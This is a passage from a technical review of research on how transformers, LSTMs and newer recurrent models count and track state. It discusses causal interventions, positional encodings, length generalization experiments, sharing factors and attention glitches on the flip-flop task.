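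The problem gets worse with more powerful maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm. They also used such maps to align language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out who receives an object in a sentence, and scored 100% even though the models couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, which is some reassurance about Grant and colleagues' results, particularly those that use a rotation.

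A swap can also create a hidden state that the network would never reach by itself. Suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of the point (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common methods, including a version of the alignment search, produce such states. These states are harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later stages of the network. But they can also activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use and that happens to give the predicted answer, so a successful swap is strong but not conclusive evidence.

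### Transformers go back to the input

The main transformers in the quantity study have two layers with one attention head each, and use rotary positional encoding. After the first layer, Grant and colleagues replaced the whole vector at the latest response token with one from a different sequence. In 96.4% of cases, the model continued as it would have without the replacement. In an LSTM, replacing the entire hidden state would replace all the information the network has stored about the sequence.

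The researchers replaced the vector between the transformer's two layers because a running count would have to pass through it. Before the first attention layer, no position has any information about earlier tokens, and the second layer is the last that can send information to later positions. If each position passed an updated count to the next, replacing this vector would change where the model stops. Searching directly for a running counter there also gave a poor result, an alignment score of 12.7%.

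Grant and colleagues work out how re-summing could function in an even simpler model, with one layer, no positional encoding, and neither a start token nor a trigger. For illustration, suppose that attention weighs all tokens equally and that each D has the value 1 and each R the value −1. After D D D R R the average is

(1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1) / 5 = 0.2

One more R brings it to 0, and the model should stop. The model only has to detect when there are as many R's as D's, and it can do this without a total because an average of zero means the counts are equal at any sequence length.

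The study checked this in a trained one-layer model by adding token contributions inside the attention calculation, without changing the input. This moved the end marker to the predicted place every time.

Re-summing also has trouble with large quantities, because the signal that separates "one more" from "stop" shrinks as the quantity grows. With one R still to come, the average in the example is 1/39 for 20 D's and 1/399 for 200. In an LSTM, the problem is instead that errors build up from step to step.

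### Why two layers can't carry a running count

In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023) had already distinguished counting all items in parallel from counting them one at a time, and pointed out that a fixed number of layers limits the second method. Grant and colleagues prove this limit.

Suppose each position in a transformer can compute its state only from its own token and the finished state of the position before it. At the start, only position 0 has its state. The first attention layer can compute position 1's state but not position 2's, because position 1's state wasn't finished when that layer began. The second layer computes position 2's state, and in general position t needs t layers. Reproducing 20 D's takes 40 counter updates, so a transformer that counted this way would need about 40 layers.

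The conclusion holds only if updates happen one at a time. A transformer can instead combine neighbouring tokens into pairs, then pairs into fours and fours into eights. This is called an associative scan, and it can cover 40 updates in about six layers. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that language models trained to track objects that swap places learn something close to this scan. Some of the models first ruled out some of the possible answers by using an easier feature, whether the number of swaps was even or odd. Deeper transformers can therefore work out a changing state without needing a layer for each token or relying on a plain sum.

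A model that re-sums at each position can still contain a count. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on strings with several independent types of bracket. The final vector at each position contained the current depth of each type. Removing one direction associated with depth reduced the share of fully correct strings to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. With only one layer, the model can't have passed the depth from token to token, so it computes the depth afresh at each position and then uses it for the prediction. This test is weaker evidence than a successful swap because it removed information instead of swapping it.

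### Where reading off the position becomes a shortcut

Re-summing is as much a rule as keeping a counter. The only difference is that re-summing recomputes the total at each step. Whether a trained transformer does this accurately for quantities above 20 is a separate question, and the same question applies to the LSTM's counter.

But the transformers with rotary encoding didn't fit re-summing perfectly. Grant and colleagues tested it by swapping the value that a token contributes to the sum, for instance making a D count as −1. The alignment score was 80.0%. They suspected that the models were partly using position, because in the ordinary task position gives the answer away. With the start token at position 0, three D's put the trigger at position 4 and the end marker at position 8:

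start D D D T R R R end

The end marker always stands at exactly twice the trigger's position, so a model could stop correctly without counting any D's.

To break this link, they trained other models on sequences with meaningless filler tokens (V) among the D's. The alignment score rose to 93.5%, as would be expected if these models relied more on the tokens and less on their positions. Replacing the vector after the first layer still had little effect, and the models kept their original behaviour in 94.9% of cases.

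Position may not explain the whole gap, because transformers without any positional encoding also fell short of 100%, scoring 88.2% on the task without fillers.

Whether using position is a shortcut depends on which inputs are valid. If every valid sequence looks like the ones above, "stop at twice the trigger's position" is right for all of them and is a rule for that task, though not one that counts D's. Once fillers are allowed, it fails. In the sequence

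start V D V V D T

the trigger is at position 6, so the model would stop at position 12, after five R's instead of two. A model might also have learned a separate stopping place for each trigger position. That would be a shortcut even without fillers, because it would have no answer for a trigger further along than any in training. As with other held-out values, success on the four missing quantities doesn't exclude blending the answers for neighbouring positions.

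### When the order of the tokens matters

Re-summing works for quantities because addition gives the same result in any order. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, tested networks on tasks with and without this property. The networks read 100 inputs and had to report the current state after each one. In one task, the state was a running sum modulo 8, and a four-layer transformer was right 99.3% of the time. In another, the state was the order of five objects, and each input rearranged them. Applying the same rearrangements in a different sequence can leave the objects in a different order.

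Five objects have 120 possible orders. The transformers tracked the order exactly for the first few inputs. After that, they could at best tell whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. Knowing this narrows the possible orders to 60. When the transformers got this part right, they chose the correct order about 1.7% of the time, the same as guessing among the 60. Across several tasks of this kind, shuffling the earlier inputs barely changed the predictions after the first few inputs. More training helped only a little. With four objects, a transformer trained for five million updates tracked the order reliably for only the first nine inputs.

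Recurrent networks did better on the five objects. At least one of three LSTMs and two of three GRUs learned to track the order exactly, after stages in which they could only narrow it down to a few possibilities. In a related task, Zhang and Li swapped a few directions of a GRU's hidden state between two runs, then gave both runs the same inputs. The predictions followed the swapped state, as expected if the network carries the state forward instead of recomputing it from the input.

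## Counting beyond the numbers seen in training

A network that counts correctly up to 50 may still be unable to count 51 objects. According to the research that Chang and Bisk draw on, children learn the first few numbers one at a time and then grasp a principle that applies to the whole list of number words. The principle, called *inductive counting*, is that if a number word stands for n objects, the next word in the list stands for n + 1. Chang and Bisk tested whether small networks trained from scratch learn it.

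### Setting a fair test

Training must include the word for 51, because the model can't otherwise produce it, but no rows of 51 objects, because a right answer would then no longer show induction. Longer rows also contain positions that shorter rows lack, so Chang and Bisk started each row's position numbers at a random point to train the position codes that longer rows need. They also tried the randomised positions of Ruoss and colleagues, which worked much worse here.

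They used several formats, which deal with the number words in different ways:

| Format | Example input | Correct output | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain counting | a a a | 1 2 3 | Up to 50 a's, plus the list from 1 to 100 | 51 to 100 a's |
| Helper token | b b b | 1 2 3 | Up to 50 a's and up to 100 b's | 51 to 100 a's |
| Shifted start | 40 a a a | 40 41 42 43 | Up to 50 a's, with answers up to 100 | 51 to 100 a's, with answers up to 100 |
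| Modular | Twelve a's | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 0 1 2 | Up to 50 a's | 51 to 100 a's |
| Selective | a b b a c b | 1 1 2 2 1 3 | Up to 50 letters, each at most 10 times | 51 to 100 letters, each at most 10 times |

The helper token makes the task much easier. Someone who has counted 100 bananas but never more than 50 apples can count 60 apples without induction, just by knowing that apples and bananas are counted the same way. Chang and Bisk treat the helper-token format as a sanity check.

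The shifted start is the most direct test of induction. A row that starts at 40 and has 33 a's ends on 73, so the model learns to answer an a with any number up to 100, even though no training row has more than 50 a's. Because the starting number varies, the model also can't tie each answer to a fixed place in the row.

Modular and selective counting avoid the vocabulary problem, because longer inputs need no new answers. They therefore test longer sequences but not larger numbers. Chang and Bisk also combined some formats, including a selective version in which each letter's count restarts after four.

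### Results for transformers

The transformers had one, two or four layers and an embedding dimension of 1,024. Chang and Bisk tested them without positional encoding and with sinusoidal, learned, rotary and scalar encodings. The scalar encoding stores the position as a single number in one coordinate of the embedding. The table gives the four-layer models' out-of-range accuracy in per cent. It shows the best of five random seeds, followed by the median in brackets where the appendix has one.

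| Format | None | Sinusoidal | Learned | Rotary | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain counting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helper token | 100 (100) | 72 (60) | 69 (68) | 100 (100) | 99.8 (66) |
| Helper token and shifted start | 100 (99.7) | 96 (84) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 99.8 (85) |
| Shifted start | 46 (39) | 49 (37) | 52 (27) | 98.9 (96.6) | 84 (31) |
| Modular | 12 (12) | 100 (100) | 100 (99.9) | 12 (12) | 12 (10) |
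| Selective | 100 (100) | 100 (99.8) | 100 (99.9) | 52.5 (48) | 98 (95) |
| Selective and modular | 92 (91) | 98 (70) | 97 (95) | 40 (39) | 55 (50) |

These figures are close to upper bounds. To find out what the models could achieve, Chang and Bisk tested each one every 30,000 steps and reported its best checkpoint, even when out-of-range accuracy fell later in training. Luck also made a large difference in some settings. With a shifted start and sinusoidal positions, the best two-layer model scored 78.7%, but the median was 2.0%.

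On plain counting, the models scored 0% with every encoding, even though they could recite the list to 100. To recite it, a model only has to learn which number follows which. That doesn't help in a row of a's, because the model answers after each a without receiving its previous answer as input, so it never sees the 50 that 51 should follow. Counting from one given number to another does extend to longer sequences, but in that task the model reads its own earlier outputs. Training may even discourage the right answer in plain counting, since the correct answer after an a is never above 50 in the training examples.

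Chang and Bisk describe accuracy with a helper token as near-perfect for all five encodings. That description fits the version with a shifted start better than the plain version. With the plain helper token, models with sinusoidal or learned positions reached only about 70%, so some models that had counted 100 b's still couldn't reliably count 100 a's.

### How far the rotary model gets

Chang and Bisk know of no general procedure that a transformer could be using on this task, so they tested whether rotary encoding's 98.9% accuracy, which looks like successful inductive counting, held over longer distances. They trained and tested the same four-layer design with other combinations of training and test lengths. The last column below is the training length plus the accuracy times the number of out-of-range positions. This is the point the model would have reached if all its right answers came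 before its first mistake.

| Longest row in training | Longest row in test | Out-of-range accuracy | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 84.3% | 46 |
| 25 | 100 | 30.9% | 48 |
| 25 | 200 | 11.4% | 45 |
| 50 | 100 | 98.9% | 99 |
| 50 | 200 | 22.1% | 83 |

Chang and Bisk conclude that accuracy falls as the ratio of test length to training length grows. Their published averages suggest that the models trained on 25 a's get to about 45 or 48 however long the test is, so they may extend a little less than twofold and then fail. The averages can't confirm this, since some of the correct answers might lie beyond that point.

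A model that stops counting correctly at twice its training length hasn't learned the rule as defined here, but it has done more than store 50 answers. It may read the count from the distance back to the starting number, which equals the number of a's. Rotary encoding represents distance directly, and a model might extend this somewhat beyond the distances it saw in training. Chang and Bisk didn't test this explanation.

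### Why modular counting needs positions

For modular counting, Chang and Bisk propose a two-step procedure. The model first finds the start of the row, then works out how far the current position is from it, keeping only the last digit. If the row starts at position 37, the a at position 50 is 13 places later, so it is the fourteenth a and the answer is 4.

If all the tokens are identical, the first step is impossible without positional encoding, and rotary encoding doesn't help, as explained earlier. Chang and Bisk tested this separately by training one-layer models to mark the first token in a row of identical tokens. Models with sinusoidal, learned or scalar positions always marked the correct token, even in rows of 128 after training on rows of 50, while models with rotary or no encoding never did.

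The second step needs internal vectors that group positions by their last digit. In two-layer models with sinusoidal or learned positions, plots of these vectors show ten clear groups. Plots for models with scalar positions don't, which probably explains why those models find the first token but can't count beyond the training range. Chang and Bisk suspect that a single coordinate isn't enough to build such groups.

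Models with rotary encoding or no position encoding scored 12% inside the training range, about what a constant guess would get, so their 12% outside it isn't a failure to extend a learned count. When Chang and Bisk added a start token, accuracy inside the range rose to 100% for both. Outside the range, four-layer models reached 42% with rotary encoding and 9% with none. The shifted-start format already begins with a distinct token, and so did the data for the helper-token task, by accident, so it is risky to compare encodings across rows of the results table.

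The procedure with 100% accuracy reads positions instead of counting a's. This is a rule for rows that contain only a's, because position and count always agree there, but it would fail if other tokens could appear between the a's. With learned positions, it also can't work beyond the end of the position table.

*Rational Transductors* (2026) shows how much the random starting point matters. A standard transformer learned to count modulo 5 on sequences of 40 tokens, with learned positions that always started at 1. Accuracy fell to chance as soon as sequences exceeded 40 tokens because, as in the experiment by Singh and colleagues, the later position vectors had never been trained. The paper's own design, which adds a recurrent state and drops the positional encoding, kept working on much longer sequences.

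### Why selective counting doesn't

In selective counting, the answer depends only on how many earlier letters match the current one, not on any letter's position. Chang and Bisk propose that the model again finds the first token and uses it as the start marker in the method described earlier.

Here the model can find the first token without positional encoding, because that token attends only to itself, while every later token receives a mix of different letters. A one-layer model with four dimensions learned to tell the first token from the rest and kept doing so on longer sequences.

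After that, positional information mainly hurts performance. Models without positional encoding reached 94% accuracy with two layers, whereas those with sinusoidal or learned positions needed four layers to do well. An explicit start token removed most of this difference. In one-layer models, it raised out-of-range accuracy from 9% to 99.5% without positional encoding and from 11% to 99.4% with learned positions.

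Rotary encoding is harder for a model to ignore because it changes every attention score according to distance, and tends to favour recent tokens. Chang and Bisk found that the attention score between two given letters varied with their positions most in the rotary model and least in the one with learned positions. Adding a start token raised the rotary model's score from 30% to 68% with one layer but lowered it from 49% to 41% with two, so their claim that a start token doesn't help rotary encoding is only partly true.

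So the best encoding depends on whether position is useful for the task. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* also shows that different tasks need different encodings, which current theories of what transformers can do don't account for.

### Recurrent networks, old and new

Chang and Bisk ran the same tests on the LSTM, a plain recurrent network (RNN) without gates, and three newer recurrent designs that allow parallel training (S4, Mamba and RWKV). The table shows the best out-of-range accuracy, in per cent, across one, two and four layers.

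| Format | RNN | LSTM | S4 | Mamba | RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper token | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77 | 100 |
| Helper token and shifted start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shifted start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 94 |
| Modular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 17 | 13 |
| Selective | 95 | 100 | 73 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Selective and modular | 100 | 100 | 38 | 61 | 83 |

The LSTM needed only one layer for all its perfect scores, and its medians were also 100%. The plain RNN fell slightly short on selective counting. None of the newer designs did well on every task, and some of their best scores were lucky. For example, Mamba scored 99.9% with a shifted start using a two-layer model, but the median for that model was 48.5%.

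This is strong evidence that LSTMs learn to count beyond their training range more readily than transformers do. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite it to support their view that recurrence makes a network more likely to learn an update it can reuse at every step. But the comparison isn't quite even, because Chang and Bisk chose the best learning rate, width and other settings for each recurrent design, while they describe a single configuration for the transformers. They also report no recurrent results for plain counting, the format on which every transformer scored 0%. The tests end at twice the training length, so they wouldn't reveal the slow drift in an LSTM's counter described in the previous section.

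To explain the weaker results of the newer designs, Chang and Bisk point to the way they update their state. In simplified form, the update is

new state = A × old state + B × current token

The plain RNN also passes the result through a non-linear function at every step. Leaving out this function makes parallel training possible. With a fixed A, the state after three tokens is A²B·x₁ + AB·x₂ + B·x₃, which a computer can calculate without going through the steps in order. Chang and Bisk suspect that leaving it out also makes the state less flexible.

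But a linear update is enough for some kinds of counting. With A and B both equal to 1, it adds one for each a. To count modulo 10, it can rotate a point by 36 degrees each time, so the point returns to the start after ten steps. S4 has a linear update and scored 100% on both tasks.

The details of A may matter more. RWKV and the standard version of Mamba multiply their old state by factors between 0 and 1, which can shrink a number but can't rotate it or change its sign. On a row of identical tokens, the state therefore settles towards a fixed value instead of cycling, which is consistent with both designs failing at modular counting. S4's factors can rotate the state but are the same for every token. In Mamba and RWKV they depend on the token, which may be why those two did better on selective counting. This account fits the table, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of A.

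Some of the failures may also come from training rather than design. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* traces such failures to states that the network never reached in training. It reports that simple changes to training let these models handle sequences much longer than those they were trained on. Nobody seems to have repeated Chang and Bisk's counting tests with those changes.

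### Earlier comparisons

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, compared small transformers and LSTMs on 27 artificial languages. After each symbol, the network had to predict which symbols could come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right.

In this study, LSTMs got all seven regular languages right, while transformers failed on three. People sometimes describe the seven as counting languages, as Ouellette and colleagues do, but a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise a regular language without an unlimited counter. The three that transformers failed on involve remainders or whether a number is odd or even. One of them, for instance, requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s.

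Transformers did much better on the nine languages that do need a counter, but only when they had no positional encoding. In one of these languages, each string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's and then the same number of c's. *Evaluating Transformer's Ability to Learn Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages* (Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) later repeated the test. Both studies trained on strings with up to 50 of each letter, and the table shows accuracy on longer strings.

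| Study | Network | 51 to 100 of each letter | 101 to 150 of each letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | LSTM | 100% | 97.8% |
| | Transformer, no encoding | 100% | 100% |
| | Transformer, absolute positions | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| | Transformer, relative positions | 31.3% | 22.0% |
| Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld | LSTM | 100% | 100% |
| | Transformer, no encoding | 100% | 36.0% |

The two results for transformers without positional encoding differ sharply at the longest lengths, perhaps partly because Bhattamishra and colleagues averaged the five best of up to 162 configurations, whereas Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld averaged three random seeds. Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld's LSTMs were also unreliable with four letters instead of three, getting only 48.7% of the longest strings right, while their transformers got 24.0%.

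Transformers can do well here without inductive counting because they never have to output a number. For languages of matched brackets, Bhattamishra and colleagues found that attention averaged +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. This average had a correlation of about 0.99 with the number of open brackets divided by the length of the string. Small transformers use the same re-summing to reproduce a quantity.

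Re-summing works less well when a symbol cancels everything before it. In a bracket language with a reset symbol, a one-layer transformer without positional encoding got 38.9% of the longer strings right, compared with 99.2% for two layers and 100% for the LSTM. With only one layer, the reset symbol contributes the same value whatever came before it, so it can't subtract the right amount.

### Normalization as an explanation

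Ouellette and colleagues looked inside the network for the cause of transformers' counting failures. They gave the model a grid of coloured cells, and it had to output, for each cell, how many cells shared its colour. The training grids were no larger than 6 by 6. A standard one-layer transformer got about 32% of the 6 by 6 grids right and did no better on larger ones.

They blamed softmax and *layer normalization*, a standard step that also rescales numbers. Layer normalization subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, then divides by their spread. It turns (5, 0, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 0, 0) into the same vector, so a count of 5 looks like a count of 10.

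When Ouellette and colleagues removed both operations and simplified the feed-forward layer, accuracy was 100% even on 100 by 100 grids. When they put layer normalization back into the attention part alone, accuracy was still 99.97% on 6 by 6 grids but fell to 81% at 10 by 10 and 30% at 15 by 15. The model had learned to keep the spread of its vectors nearly constant, which cancelled the effect of dividing by that spread, but this worked only for the counts it had seen in training.

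Ouellette and colleagues' experiment shows that layer normalization can stop a model's count from extending beyond the numbers seen in training. It doesn't support their broader claim that standard transformers can't learn to count in a way that generalizes. Their model had one layer and no start token, and a start token avoids the softmax problem. Chang and Bisk's transformers used both layer normalization and softmax and still counted selectively on longer sequences. Ouellette and colleagues' model also output its counts as plain numbers, so it could answer 400 without having learned a word for it. This avoided the main obstacle in inductive counting.

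### What later work changed

The newer studies explain some of the older failures. In 2020, Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers trained to recognise rows with an even number of a's couldn't do so on longer rows. With learned position vectors, accuracy was 100% at training lengths and 0% beyond them, and the vectors had come to alternate between two values. When the researchers supplied an alternating code by hand, the model was also perfect on longer rows, but the same code failed completely when the number of a's had to be a multiple of four. Chang and Bisk's random starting points allowed the model to learn a suitable code and use it on longer rows, so the apparent inability to count in cycles was partly due to untrained positions.

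Parity remains hard because position in a mixed string of 0s and 1s doesn't reveal whether the number of 1s is odd or even. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* found in 2026 that small transformers failed to fit even their training data on parity. They did learn to decide which of two symbols was more common, and could still do so on longer inputs. The failure to fit the training data on parity suggests that the difficulty is in finding the right weights, whereas several theories predict that parity is hard because no suitable transformer exists.

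*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) tested transformers with recurrence, which lets them run the same computation repeatedly, on state-tracking tasks. The models could handle longer sequences with more recurrence, while making an ordinary transformer larger brought no comparable gain. But the benefit depended on how the input represented each operation and its position, and accuracy still fell close to chance on much longer sequences.

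## How much data each architecture needs, and whether it learns one rule for all lengths

A model's failures on longer sequences would matter less if its training data covered every length it would be used on. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how much data a model needs in that case. Across their more than 200,000 training runs, they tested each model on new sequences of the same lengths as its training data.

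### Finding the smallest sufficient training set

The main task is modular addition. For the input 2 1 0 3 4 and modulus 5, the running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0. The models learned from one of three kinds of supervision:

| Supervision | What the model must output |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 0, after reading the whole input |
| Written totals | 2 3 3 1 0, one after another, after reading the whole input |
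| Aligned totals | 2 on reading the 2, 3 on reading the 1, 3 on reading the 0, and so on |

With written totals, the model can read its earlier totals, so each step only requires adding one number to the last one. With aligned totals, it learns from the same information but never receives its own totals as input.

For each combination of supervision, modulus and length, the researchers looked for the *minimal sample size*, the smallest training set from which a model can learn the task. At each size they trained up to 15 models, using three learning rates and five random starting points. They counted a size as sufficient if at least one model's loss fell below 0.0001 on validation sequences. They tried a smaller set after a success and a larger one after a failure, up to 16 million examples.

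Because one success in 15 is enough, the minimal sample size doesn't show how much data makes success likely.

### The cheapest supervision differs between architectures

These are the minimal sample sizes for models that had to handle every length from 2 up to the maximum:

| Task and supervision | Maximum length | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, answer only | 10 | 549 | 21 |
| Parity, answer only | 20 | Not learned | 64 |
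| Parity, answer only | 30 | Not learned | 54 |
| Modulus 5, aligned totals | 20 | About 2 million | 80 |
| Modulus 5, written totals | 20 | 1,700 | 68,100 |
| Modulus 5, written totals | 30 | 1,700 | 2.1 million |

There are only 2,044 strings of 0s and 1s with 2 to 10 digits, so the transformer needed more than a quarter of them to learn parity from answers alone. On strings of up to 20 digits, it failed even when trained on nearly all of the 2.1 million possible strings.

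The transformer needed 2 million examples to learn aligned totals, about 25,000 times as many as the LSTM. About 119 trillion sequences are possible there, so the transformer can't have succeeded by storing the answers. It found some general procedure for those lengths.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) also finds that success on parity depends strongly on supervision. Small transformers trained on answers alone reached 66% accuracy on inputs of length 8 and 50%, which is chance level, on longer ones. When they were trained with a running target at every position, 15 of 18 runs solved the task.

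The LSTM has limits too. Trained only on answers, it learned addition modulo 5 up to length 10 but not up to length 20, and it didn't learn addition modulo 20 at any length. Including shorter sequences reduced the number of examples it needed to learn parity from answers alone, from 309 when every string had 30 digits to 54 when lengths ranged from 2 to 30. A two-digit string shows almost directly how one more digit changes the answer, whereas the single answer for a 30-digit string depends on 30 updates.

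With aligned totals, the LSTM needed fewer training sequences when the sequences were longer. At modulus 5, it needed 153 for lengths up to 5, 107 up to 10, 80 up to 20 and 47 up to 30. Longer sequences contain more totals, and multiplying each figure by the average length gives roughly 500 to 900 totals in every case. The LSTM therefore seems to need a certain number of examples of the update, wherever they occur in a sequence, as one would expect of a network that applies the same function at every step.

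### Why written totals suit the transformer

Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that the LSTM does badly with written totals because of its limited recall. It must read the whole input before writing the first total, so it has to store every input number in order. Twenty numbers modulo 5 contain about 46 bits of information, while a single running total contains about 2.3. The LSTM in the main experiments has a hidden state of 768 values, which should have room for 46 bits, so the difficulty is presumably in learning to store the numbers and retrieve them one at a time.

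A transformer doesn't have this problem because the input remains available. To write the next total, it can attend to the last total and the next input number. But with aligned totals, it has to recompute each total from the input in one pass instead of keeping a running state, which gets harder as sequences grow.

So which architecture needs less data depends on the form of supervision. The LSTM needs far less when the supervision follows its own order of computation or gives only the answer, and the transformer needs far less when it can write out its steps after reading the input.

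### The sharing factor

To find out whether examples of one length help a model with other lengths, Ebrahimi and colleagues define a *sharing factor*:

sharing factor = total examples needed by separate models, one per length / examples needed by one model for all lengths

Suppose separate models for lengths 2, 3 and 4 need 100, 200 and 300 examples, or 600 altogether. If one model can learn all three lengths from 300 examples, the sharing factor is 2. If it needs 600, the factor is 1, and training on all lengths saves no examples. If it needs 1,200, the factor is 0.5, and separate models would need half as many examples.

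For addition modulo 5 with lengths from 2 to 10, the transformer's sharing factor was about 1 or lower with every kind of supervision. It was lowest, at 0.28, with written totals, which also let transformers learn from the fewest examples. The published sample sizes roughly confirm this. A transformer that handles only one length needs about 30 examples, so nine separate models would need about 270 to 300 in total, while one model that handles all nine lengths needs 1,100.

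The recurrent networks had factors well above 1 with answers only and with aligned totals. An LSTM with aligned totals needed 95 examples for length 5 alone, 70 for length 10 alone and 107 for all lengths up to 10. If the other lengths need similar numbers of examples, its factor is around six. With written totals, the factor for recurrent networks fell to about 1.

### What the sharing factor says about mechanism

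Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers learn largely separate solutions for different lengths, and that a sharing factor below 1 means these solutions interfere with one another. The evidence is indirect, because the sharing factor compares numbers of training examples and nobody checked inside these models for separate mechanisms.

A factor below 1 can also arise without interference. In the example above, if the model learns each length separately and the training data contain equal numbers of each length, it must receive 900 examples altogether to get the 300 it needs of length 4. The factor is then 0.67. This effect could lower the factor for the transformer with aligned totals, which needed 528 examples for length 5 alone and 3,900 for length 10 alone. It can't explain the factor of 0.28 with written totals, because there the single lengths need similar numbers of examples.

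There may be another reason for the 0.28. When all inputs have the same length, the next number to add is always the same distance before the position where the model writes the total. When lengths vary, so does that distance, and the model must learn to find the right number as well as add it. This would make training on all lengths harder even if the model used one procedure throughout. The experiments don't distinguish this explanation from separate solutions for different lengths. Causal interventions could, for instance by testing whether a component that matters for one length also matters for another.

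The factor has an advantage over tests on longer sequences because every position in the test also occurs in training. The main transformer follows GPT-2's design, which has a learned vector for each position, so its failure beyond the training range is unsurprising. Untrained positions cannot explain low sharing, however. Variants with rotary encoding, modelled on Llama 3 and Pythia, showed similar patterns of sharing, as did models that tracked the order of five objects.

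### Sharing and longer sequences

The models with high sharing factors were also the ones that could handle longer sequences. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested models on sequences twice as long as any in training, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At modulus 5 with aligned totals, the LSTM scored 1.00 for every maximum length. No transformer scored above 0.04 on any task. The LSTM with written totals also scored close to 0, even though only its supervision was different.

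The link doesn't hold for every model. LSTMs that learned parity from answers alone scored 1.00 at double the training length after training on up to 5, 10 or 20 digits, but 0.02 after training on up to 30. Still, the overall pattern fits the LSTM's success at inductive counting, which also requires one update that works at every step.

*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar contrast between a transformer and recurrent models. The transformer learned to add modulo 2 and modulo 6, but only up to the training length. On a third task, tracking the order of three objects, it fitted the training sequences but failed on new ones. Two recurrent designs whose updates depend on their current state reached length 1,000 on all three tasks.

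Size doesn't seem to explain the LSTM's advantage in the main experiments. Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformer has six layers and 256 dimensions, and their LSTM has one layer and 768 dimensions, which works out to about 4.7 million weights each, apart from embeddings. But the models differ in depth and width, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recurrence. Smaller versions gave similar results. On parity up to length 10 with answers only, a two-layer transformer needed 807 examples and a 256-dimensional LSTM needed 34.

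### Rare errors in a one-bit memory

A model can also appear to have learned a rule perfectly and still break it occasionally. In 2023, Liu, Ash and colleagues, in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, studied this with a task that requires remembering a single bit. The input is a series of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. The instruction w writes the bit to memory, i means ignore it, and r means read, so the next symbol must be the bit most recently written:

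w 0 i 1 w 1 i 0 r → 1

Each training string had 512 symbols, which made up 256 instructions. About 80% of the instructions were "ignore" and 10% were "write". Liu and colleagues tested the models on two rarer kinds of string. In *sparse* strings, 98% of the instructions were "ignore" and 1% were "write", so the bit to remember was typically about ten times as far back. In *dense* strings, 10% were "ignore". The test strings also had 512 symbols, so untrained positions can't explain any errors.

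On ordinary strings, the transformers made no errors in 26,508 reads, except for a few models that hadn't finished learning. On sparse and dense strings, most of them made occasional errors. The error rate varied widely between random seeds and between stages of the same training run.

The LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs. It had one layer and 133,000 weights and trained for 500 steps, whereas the main transformer had 19 million weights and trained for 10,000 steps. An LSTM can solve the task by keeping its memory unchanged until the next "write". A transformer has to find the latest "write" again at every read, and according to Liu and colleagues, this can fail because attention spreads over too many symbols or concentrates on the wrong "write".

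Liu and colleagues show the transformers' error rates only in plots, but two later papers, *Contextual Position Encoding* (2024) and *PaTH Attention* (2025), give numerical error rates for smaller models. Each paper proposes a new way to encode position and tests it on this task. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

| Paper and model size | Encoding | Ordinary strings | Sparse strings | Dense strings |
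|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Contextual Position Encoding*, four layers | Absolute | 6.8% | 21.7% | – |
| | Rotary | 1.8% | 20.3% | – |
| | Contextual | 0.0% | 4.9% | – |
| *PaTH Attention*, one layer | Rotary | 6.9% | 40.3% | 0.01% |
| | PaTH | 0% | 0.0001% | 0% |

The models with standard encodings made errors even on ordinary strings, so their error rates are probably not typical of Liu and colleagues' larger transformers. The two new encodings depend on the string's content. Contextual encoding lets the model count only selected symbols when it measures distance. If it counts only "write" instructions, the latest one is always at distance one, however many "ignore" instructions follow it. In PaTH, the attention score between two symbols depends on the symbols between them, so a later "write" can in principle cancel an earlier one.

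Liu and colleagues had tried simpler remedies. Training on many of the rare sparse and dense strings worked best, and 6 of 25 runs then made no detectable errors. More training on ordinary strings, or a larger model, helped much less. Randomly zeroing about half of the embedding values during training cut errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold, and penalising spread-out attention cut errors about tenfold. Across 10,625 transformers, no setting without rare strings in the training data reliably removed the errors.

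All the sparse and dense strings could have occurred in training, although most were extremely unlikely to. The transformers therefore made these errors on valid inputs of a familiar length, and a test on ordinary strings would have missed them. The errors look more like the result of an unreliable version of the right procedure than of only a shortcut, such as looking at the last few symbols. Liu and colleagues point out that a model using such a shortcut would do no better than guessing on most sparse strings, whereas their transformers were mostly right.

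### A wider range of languages

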